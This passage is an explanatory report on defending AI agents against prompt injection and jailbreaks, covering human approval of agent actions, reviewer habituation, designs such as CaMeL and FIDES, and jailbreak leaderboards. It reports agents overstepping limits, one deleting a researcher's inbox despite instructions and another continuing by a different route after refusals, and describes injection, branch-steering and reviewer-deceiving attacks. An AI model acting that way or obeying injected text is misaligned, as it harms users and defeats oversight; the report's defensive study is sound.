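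The agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An injection that can make an agent send a file could also make it treat sending the file as needing no approval, so telling the model to ask first is not a dependable control. The instruction can also fail when no attacker is involved. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and did not stop when told to. Software outside the model therefore has to hold the action until it is approved.

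A person reviewing an agent's action can be allowed to edit it as well as approve or reject it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers one mode where the user only confirms the action and another where a person can first change its details or add context, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). If an agent proposed paying the right supplier the wrong amount, the second mode would let a person correct the amount before approving the payment.

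The person approving an action also needs to know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, actions were approved automatically. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a command to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

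A summary written by the agent isn't a safe substitute for the details of the action. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks that show reviewers harmless-looking summaries, or that send so many requests that reviewers stop paying attention. Ordinary software should therefore take the recipient, the amount and the exact data from the action itself and show them to the reviewer. For the invoice request, it could also show that the recipient's address came from a stranger's email.

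A user's refusal of an agent's request can also be ambiguous. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. The practitioner could not tell whether the agent was still respecting the intended limit. A user who refuses to let an agent email a file may object to the email or to anyone outside the organisation seeing the file, and the software should let them say which.

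### How often people approve by habit

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may be more attentive when a request is rare and covers a whole task, though they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

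Anthropic tested attention to permission requests more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code without knowing what the study measured. Once per session, the software replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous one. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. This is a weaker explanation for the fall during a session, because the conditions did not change. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing manual approval with auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions.

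Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. People refused only 6 of the commands it allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943, less than one percentage point more. For requests like these, an inattentive human reviewer adds very little protection to a good automated check.

The evidence that auto mode stops prompt injection is weaker than its main test result suggests. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode, so it had few successful attacks to prevent. The firm had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, not against auto mode. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, an equivalent automated reviewer reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Willison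 thinks automatic review is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent evidence before accepting that it has solved prompt injection. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Habit only partly explains why people approve actions that go beyond the task. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve every action allowed these 7 actions 40% of the time, even though they had little time to become tired and each request described the action in plain language. Some of the extra actions may have seemed helpful, and 88% of these participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Without that action, the approval rate falls to 32%, but some participants still let the assistant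 read their bank transactions or permanently delete an old timesheet.

Yan also tested whether people do better when they set rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% in the group that was asked to approve each action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Nobody could lose money or data in the study's simulation, so the exact rates may not carry over to real use. But the results give organisations little reason to expect that staff will protect themselves by writing their own rules.

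People who review agents' code show a similar pattern over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of Copilot's code and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of code from Devin, another agent. The paper favours habit as the explanation because reviewers also put less effort into their comments, although the code may have improved or the reviewers may have had good reason to trust it more.

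### Asking less often

Each request for approval also makes the next one less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two safeguards for the same coding agent, one that asks the user for approval five times and one that asks hundreds of times. The user is likely to approve a dangerous action late in the longer series, so the safeguard that asks more often can be less safe. Reviewers in the study also judged 125 agent actions and agreed only moderately about which were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. An organisation therefore has to decide in advance what counts as risky, or the answer will depend on the reviewer.

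Sandboxing can remove many of the permission requests. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that it reduced them by 84% in the company's internal use, because Claude Code no longer had to ask about actions inside the sandbox. The figure comes from one company's staff and doesn't measure how many attacks sandboxing prevented. Still, the testers' results suggest that people would examine requests more carefully if there were fewer of them.

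Without relief from permission requests, many users turn them off themselves. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or turned off permission requests for shell commands. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. That may be a sensible way for an expert to supervise, but interrupting comes too late for an action that takes effect at once, such as sending a file.

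Researchers have also proposed ways to keep reviewers alert. *Habituation at the Gate* suggests rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests adding deliberate friction, so that reviewers must engage with the agent's output before accepting it, and monitoring whether they still ask for more information when the stakes rise. These measures take reviewers' time, so they suit rare and serious decisions better than routine ones.

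An email assistant designed along these lines could sort messages and save drafts without asking. It could also send short replies to people its owner already writes to, up to a daily limit, with software enforcing these restrictions. It would ask only before sending an attachment or writing to a new address, and the request would show the recipient, the file and the message that prompted the action.

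## Can software guarantee that untrusted text does not choose the model's actions?

Sandboxes, spending caps and approval rules limit what an attacker can do after taking control of an agent. Other designs try to stop untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions, even if a model obeys every instruction hidden in it. Ordinary software decides which actions can run, so these designs don't rely on a model noticing the injection. David C advises designers to focus more on such deterministic safeguards than on keeping malicious text away from the model. These designs can give a guarantee, but it covers less than a buyer might assume, and the strictest ones make an agent much less useful.

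### One model plans and another reads

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and can call tools, but never receives outside content. The quarantined model reads that content and has no tools. When the plan requires an email summary, ordinary software passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary under a name such as "$email-summary-1". The privileged model can then tell the software to display that item without receiving its text.

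Suppose a mailbox's owner asks for a summary of new messages, and one of them is the stranger's request for the March invoices. The privileged model has planned only to read and summarise, so the plan contains no forwarding step. The quarantined model may follow the stranger's instructions, but it has no tool for forwarding messages, so the most it can do is write a misleading summary.

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich found a gap in this design. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and explains that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address. An injection in the notes can't change the steps of the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then follows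 its plan and sends the document to the attacker.

### How CaMeL stops the wrong address

Debenedetti and colleagues built a system called CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") to close this gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. For Bob's document, a simplified program might look like this:

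```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It labels every value with where the value came from and who may read it. Anything the program derives from a value inherits that value's labels, so `address` has the same labels as the notes.

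The interpreter applies a policy before each tool call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy as a Python function that receives the requested call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A policy for `send_email` might require the recipient to be a known contact or to have permission to read the attachment.

If the notes contain an injection, the third line may return the attacker's address. The interpreter still runs the fourth line and fetches the document. At the fifth line, the policy check shows that the address came from an untrusted source and that its owner has no right to read the document, so the interpreter blocks the email or prompts the user. This check does not use a model, so persuasive wording in the notes does not affect it.

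The policy checks permission but can't verify that an address is really Bob's. If Bob has just changed jobs and the notes contain his new address, the interpreter will block that email too, or ask the user about it. An attacker could instead change the document's name, and the policy will let the software send that document to Bob if he has permission to read it.

The design also helps protect privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's computer. The company that provides the privileged model then never sees the contents of the notes.

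### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL's guarantee has two parts. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the first, which it calls control-flow integrity. The user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions, determine a program in advance. The program specifies which tools run, and in what order, for any values the tools might return, and the agent never makes a call outside the program. Untrusted text can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a branch.

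Second, the interpreter applies the policies to every tool call. How much this protects depends on the policies. A CaMeL agent with no policies would still follow its program, but it would send Bob's document to the attacker.

Neither part ensures that the agent's answers are true. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude misleading summaries from what they try to prevent. Attackers can also pass false data through permitted actions. In tests for *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), such attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL's normal mode and never against its strict mode.

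An attacker can also exploit the branches in a plan without giving the agent any instruction. If a plan books a hotel when its reviews are good, someone who posts false reviews can trigger the booking. The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planner can't see the pages in advance and has to write branches for many possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extended CaMeL to such agents and named the problem "branch steering".

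Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) found in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* that these attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time against the extended CaMeL, almost as often as against an ordinary agent (90.5%). Their system, COBRA, also fixes in advance which values and destinations each branch may use. It stopped all the attacks and kept 97% usefulness when there was no attack. These results so far come only from the researchers' own benchmark of 101 tasks.

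Private information can also leak through what the agent visibly does. If a program opens a web page only when the user's bank balance is low, the page's owner learns something about the balance from the visit. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two similar leaks, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that CaMeL's labels can miss what a program reveals by not taking a branch. A single leak may reveal only one bit, such as a yes or a no.

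The guarantee also assumes that the labels are right. CaMeL treats the user's own message as trusted, so if the user pastes in text from an attacker's website, the privileged model reads it as part of the request. Narisetty and colleagues expect real deployments to fail at labelling, because somebody has to decide which part of an email or which upstream system to trust.

Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, which CaMeL's developers list among its main limitations. Willison is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, and admits that he finds such rules hard even after two decades of working on application security. Developers could supply sensible defaults, but they can't know which colleagues may receive a particular contract.

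### Results on AgentDojo

Most published results for these designs come from *AgentDojo* (2024), one of the benchmarks on which Liu tested detectors. It combines 97 ordinary tasks in simulated accounts with attackers' goals, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server, and the original version had 629 combinations. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the benchmark places each injection where an outsider's text would normally appear, such as in the body of an email. After the agent finishes, software checks the simulated accounts for the attack's effects, such as a money transfer or a sent email, so scoring doesn't require another model to judge the outcome.

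With OpenAI's o3, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and stopped every attack it was designed to stop. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues, who cite these figures, note that the attacks were a fixed set and were not designed to beat CaMeL.

Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, tested newer models on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. They found that the guarantee can fail when one CaMeL agent gives work to another, because text that the first agent handled as data can become part of the second agent's instructions. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of values, which it can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction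 that depends on a tool's output.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded in 949 test cases for each model.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but adding CaMeL still made the agent less useful. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across the five models, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. The losses were smaller for stronger models, probably because they are better at writing a program for data they haven't seen. Even so, the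 researchers first had to describe each tool's output format, because a planner can't look at an output and adapt.

For an organisation that uses one of the newest models, the reason to use CaMeL is therefore to protect against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect weak attacks, and note that every frontier model has failed under large-scale adaptive testing. A model that has resisted 949 attacks may still follow the next one. With CaMeL, if the program contains no step that sends email, untrusted text can't add one, however it is worded.

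### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

The AgentDojo benchmark favours designs with a fixed plan. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. An agent asked to pay the bill in a file, for example, needs no such change because it can tell from the request alone that it has to read the file and then send money. Real tasks often involve steps that the request doesn't mention, such as logging in before checking out at an online shop.

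Each of the 60 tasks in AgentDyn, by Li and colleagues, requires the agent to replan and to follow at least one helpful instruction from outside. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in the main comparison, while GPT-4o without a defence completed 53%. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but that is weak evidence of security because it completed no tasks. DRIFT, which has the same lead author as AgentDyn, starts with a plan and can revise it. It completed 12% to 37% of the tasks, and 0.8% to 5.9% of attacks against it succeeded.

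How the user words a request makes a large difference. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, divided AgentDojo's tasks into three groups:

- Requests that state the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one the user has typed out.
- Requests that state the action but leave details to a document, such as paying the bill in a file.
- Requests that leave the action itself to outside content, such as doing everything on a to-do list at a web address.

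The benchmark's standard attack succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o-mini 87.5% of the time on requests in the last group, compared with 43.3% and 63.9% in the other two. A program can't separate instructions from data in the to-do list, because the user wants the agent to treat the list as instructions. People who use an agent with a fixed plan are therefore better protected, and probably get more work finished, if they say what they want done.

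Ma and colleagues also attacked ten defences with injections that a model revised after each failure. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. ROPE, which some of the same researchers developed, accepts a sensitive value such as a payee only if it can trace the value back to the user. ROPE reduced the share of completed tasks by at most 7 percentage points, and attacks against it succeeded no more than 11% of the time in any of the three groups.

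A small test from November 2026, reported in *The Devil is in the Context*, found an even sharper trade-off. Attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence, 7.5% with PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and remove injections, and 2.5% with CaMeL. But the agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and only 27.5% with CaMeL. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases. If so, CaMeL stopped two more attacks than PromptArmor, too few to rank them on security, but the agent completed about 25 fewer tasks with it.

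### Six designs for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They instead describe six patterns, which designers can combine, that restrict an agent's freedom but still let it do useful work. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

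| Pattern | How it works | A task it suits | What the agent can no longer do | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Linking customers to their last order or the password page | Invent an action or react to a result | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside content | Emailing today's schedule to the user's boss | Change the steps after reading | Rewrite the email's text through a calendar entry |
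| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools examines each document and returns a simple answer, such as yes or no | Finding this month's invoices and sending them to the accounts department | Read the documents side by side | Make a false file count as an invoice |
| Dual LLM | A planner uses stored answers that it can't see | Handling email or bookings | Adjust the plan to what a message says | Supply a false value, such as an address |
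| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Calendar and email tasks with several steps | Take a step that the program lacks | Alter the text that the program passes along |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Quoting the price of a car | Refer back to the user's own words | Influence the first step, such as the database search |

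The recruitment tool that scores CVs fits the map-reduce pattern well. A separate model could read each CV and return only a number, and ordinary software could sort the numbers. Hidden text in a CV could still raise that candidate's score, but it couldn't lower a rival's or make the tool send an email. The employer could no longer ask one model which of two candidates writes better, because no model would see both CVs.

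Context minimisation is the only pattern aimed at the user's own message. A customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a price might add text intended to get a large discount. The software turns the request into a database search, then deletes the message, so the model that writes the quote receives only the search results.

### Checking labels without fixing the plan

An agent can also use labels without fixing a program in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers in which the model chooses each step as it goes and software checks the labels before a tool runs. In tests on AgentDojo, FIDES made the agent modestly less useful.

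FIDES gives each piece of content one label for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and one for confidentiality, which can be a list of permitted readers. Anything the agent derives from several sources gets the most restrictive combination of their labels. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker in it. Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales, and another is from Marco, who wants to know the figures but isn't yet entitled to them. Once the agent has read both, the permitted readers of any reply are

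{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco isn't in the result, so the software won't send him the reply without Alex's approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply without asking Alex.

The same check also stops the theft of secrets. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that handles bug reports on a public code repository. One report contains hidden instructions to publish the project's secret credentials. If the model obeys and opens the credentials file, the software marks everything in the prompt as private, and the tool that posts public comments rejects private material.

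This kind of agent can react to what it reads, so it should handle tasks that need replanning better than CaMeL does. But untrusted text can influence any action that the policies allow. A setting, on by default, reduces this influence by hiding untrusted text from the main model and sending it to a quarantined one. The agent then works from summaries, and the developer pays for a second model.

These designs are only beginning to reach products. Microsoft released FIDES in its Agent Framework in May 2026 as an experimental feature, and GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has experimental support for it. Sophos reported that CaMeL had no production-grade implementation.

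Microsoft lists several weaknesses in its release. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats its output as trusted and public, so one omission can remove the protection without warning. Also, after one untrusted message enters the prompt, the rest of the session counts as untrusted unless the developer removes that message. An email assistant that opened a stranger's message might then need approval for nearly everything it sent, and its owner would soon be approving out of habit.

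GitHub's connector for agents labels files from private repositories as trusted, so an attacker who gained access to one could write text there that the software would treat as trusted.

CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks every path through an agent's program for rule violations before any tool runs. Suppose a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from its network, and the program lacks that step. CaMeL would detect the problem only when it reached the disconnection, perhaps after a long investigation that would then be wasted. CaMeLoT detects it before the investigation starts and shows the planner the path that breaks the rule, so that the planner can repair the program. CaMeLoT has to simplify loops to check every path, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

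A deployer that can't rebuild its agent could use Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions and can work with an unmodified agent. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools on similar principles, tested it on part of AgentDojo with a small open model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they adapted to it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They tried only one kind of adaptive attack, so a stronger one might succeed. Under attack, the agent completed 27% of its tasks with Progent and 45% without it, and each task required about 15 times as many model calls, because Progent uses a model to write and update the permissions.

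Microsoft expects that planners that know the labels and policies will avoid many blocked actions and unnecessary approval requests. It recommends ordinary tool calls without labels for an agent that has no privileged tools and whose worst outcome is a wrong answer.

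## How should safeguards be tested, and what does a test result show?

A perfect score like GPT-5.5's on Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark may only mean that the attacks were weak. An attack success rate depends on the attacker's skill and number of attempts as well as on the safeguards, so readers need to know how the testers obtained it to interpret it.

### Defining the test

Testers should first write down the attacker's goal, skill, time, budget and knowledge of the defences. For an email assistant, the attacker might be a fraudster who wants the March invoices. The fraudster has one afternoon and an account on the same product to practise with, but has never seen the system prompt. An assistant that resists this fraudster might still fail against a criminal group with a month and a leaked copy of the prompt.

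The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, advises providers to derive these goals from their own rules. For example, AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* turns a policy that forbids users from carrying out cyberattacks into a requirement that safeguards prevent them from doing so. Providers should also state which attackers they have in mind and what they assume about those attackers.

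The test should cover the whole system that people will use. Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards send some requests to a fallback model. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback. A test of the main model alone would have missed these attacks.

Tests of the bare model still show what training achieves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent, without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This result is a reason not to rely on the model's own judgement, but it doesn't show how many such requests would get past the production safeguards.

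A test also needs harmless requests, to measure false positives. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. The harmless requests cover the same subjects as the harmful ones. A deployer should keep the two figures separate, since a combined score can stay the same while one figure gets worse.

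Safeguards can also stop an agent from finishing its work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a difference in their scores shows how much the stricter safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower. As paddo points out, the cybersecurity safeguards caused this loss on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

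### Fixed lists and adaptive attacks

The cheapest way to test a system is to run a fixed list of attacks against it. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, built a jailbreak test of this kind. The test measures a model's safety on ordinary test prompts and again under a standard set of attacks. MLCommons calls the difference the "Resilience Gap". The same automated grader scores both rounds, so a change of grader can't explain the gap. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that the average safety score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack, and that 35 of them received a lower grade.

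When a benchmark uses a fixed list of attacks, an organisation can repeat the test after an update and see whether the system has changed. But a provider can train its model against the published attacks, and a fixed attack does not adapt when the model refuses it. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou warned that such benchmarks create a false sense of security.

In an adaptive test, a person or program sees how the system responds and revises the attack. Nasr and colleagues used this method to break 12 published defences, some of which had stopped nearly all fixed attacks. Adaptive tests cost more, and their results depend heavily on who takes part. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on a public contest in November 2026 in which 4,508 people attacked 26 models. Of these people, 1,179 broke at least one model, with 157,308 successful attacks between them. An organisation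 that hired five participants at random would have had about a one in five chance of getting nobody who broke a model.

The contest's overall success rate was 2.8% per attempt. Because attackers can retry, testers should also report how many goals the attackers achieved within a stated number of attempts.

### Why two success rates may not be comparable

Testers can calculate different success rates from the same results. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts on each of ten tasks and succeeds 20 times, always on the same task. The attacker has succeeded in 2% of all attempts, on 10% of tasks, and in 20% of attempts on the weak task. All three figures are correct, but a supplier may publish only the lowest.

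The form of the attack matters too. Cisco tested 15 models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker could keep trying.

| Model | Success rate, single message | Success rate, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |

Opus 4.5 did better than GPT-5.4 on both tests. But it would have looked about four times as vulnerable as GPT-5.4 if Anthropic had published only the conversation result and OpenAI only the single-message result.

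No standard correction converts one kind of result into the other. The attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose by more than 54 percentage points in conversation, while the rates for three Amazon models fell. A single setting can also change the result. In the conversation test, the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast was 44.83 points lower with reasoning turned on. A deployer that turns reasoning off to save money may therefore be using a much more vulnerable system than the one in the published test.

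### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

Models are easier to compare when one organisation runs the same attacks on all of them. FAR.AI did this for its AI Security Leaderboard, which it launched in July 2026 with the flagship models of four providers.

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Software combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500 combinations. The attacks were meant to get models to answer 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests are for specific technical content, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half are less technical but more openly harmful.

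Three automated graders scored each answer. An attack succeeded only if the answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist.

Running every attack on every request would have taken more than two million prompts, so the researchers worked in stages:

1. They tried each attack on 8 requests per domain and kept it for that domain if it worked on at least 4.
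2. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 other requests in the domain and again kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the attacks that were left on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack that worked on at least 75% of them, or 54 requests, counted as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
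|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that getting past Grok 4.5's safeguards for cyberattacks alone costs $24. The leaderboard's estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

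They also assume that the attacker searches at random. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%. The expert mostly did better in the domains where random search had worked, so a cheap automated search was a good guide to where these two models were weak.

Universal jailbreaks may still exist for the other two models, even though the test found none. Finding none in 1,000 random attacks is statistically compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, some 300,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations of techniques would be working jailbreaks. FAR.AI therefore gives a minimum cost for these models instead of an estimate.

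The graders probably undercounted as well. People checked 600 answers and found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If these error rates were the same for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured success rate of 75%. The rates are unlikely to be that uniform, but some attacks measured just below the threshold may well have a true success rate above it.

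Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They sent only chat messages, so the results don't cover agents with tools. They also didn't check whether the dangerous answers were accurate, although they cite research finding that jailbreaks no longer make the most capable models' answers much worse.

The leaderboard scores only responses to harmful requests, which favours strict systems. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, when its classifiers still blocked almost all biology questions, so the biology result reflects a safeguard that also blocked most legitimate questions from biologists. The blocking of biology questions doesn't explain Fable 5's results in the other domains, or GPT-5.6 Sol's results.

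A newer model is not always safer. FAR.AI also tested Grok 4.3, and the expert found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology. None of them worked on Grok 4.5, but that model was at least as weak as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. The tests also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

All four companies have since released newer models. Gray Swan measures the chance that a single attempt gets help with a weapon. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures can't show whether either model would pass FAR.AI's test, because succeeding once is much easier than finding a jailbreak that works on 54 of 72 requests.

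Other rankings differ considerably from FAR.AI's. *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from the network security company F5, puts Grok 4.7 third and Claude Fable 5.1 seventh, about one point apart. F5 tested newer models with different attacks, so both rankings could be accurate. Buyers should look for the ranking whose attacks most resemble the threats they face.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. Under the standard, no known or easily found combination of the 67 techniques should reliably get usable help in the five domains. FAR.AI chose this level because several providers already use defences that meet it, so a provider that falls short lacks protection that several competitors have. A provider that passes may still be vulnerable to stronger attacks.

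For providers that fall short, Timm and colleagues recommend screening requests and answers, monitoring the model's reasoning and activations, and strengthening its instruction hierarchy. They also advise testing combinations of attack techniques, since a model that resists each technique separately may fail when an attacker uses them together.

The argument for a common minimum standard is that people can try another model when one refuses. Strict safeguards on Claude protect the public less if an equally capable model will help for $58. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public contracts. It attributes the best results to more than a year of work on layered defences, and reports that the models with those results have much more robust safeguards than their predecessors.

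### From test results to a release decision

A provider still has to decide how much resistance is enough. AISI recommends a five-step process. The provider states its requirements, describes the safeguards it plans to use, and gathers evidence that they work. It then plans how to reassess them as new jailbreaks appear, and finally decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify release. AISI advises having outsiders gather some of the evidence or review the provider's own.

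AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* builds a "safety case" for a hypothetical provider, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Red-teamers first estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. An "uplift model" then combines this with estimates of the threat and of what the AI system can do, to predict how much misuse the safeguards would prevent.

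Suppose a new jailbreak takes 40 hours of skilled work. The provider would estimate how many people might attempt one, how many would persist for 40 hours, and how much harm they could do with the model's help. It would then compare this risk estimate with a limit it had set beforehand. If participants in its bounty programme later began to find jailbreaks in four hours, the provider would recalculate the risk and might have to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

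A provider using this method must explain why a given test result is good enough. But red-teaming can measure only how many hours an attack takes. Nobody can directly observe how many would-be poisoners there are or how soon they give up, so two careful providers could reach different conclusions from the same test.

GovAI, a research organisation, proposes that providers report safeguard test results in a common form. The seven recommendations in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* include using shared benchmarks and publishing results for each category of biological risk, along with false-positive rates. Providers would also report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how capable the model is when they do. Because one model can come with different safeguards, each major version of the service, such as Fable 5.1 or Mythos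 5.1, would need its own report.

Under the proposal, providers would also state in advance how they will tighten their safeguards as models become more useful for biological weapons, and would give vetted scientists wider access under closer oversight. GovAI notes that most current evaluations cover the safeguards around the model but leave out access controls and monitoring after release.

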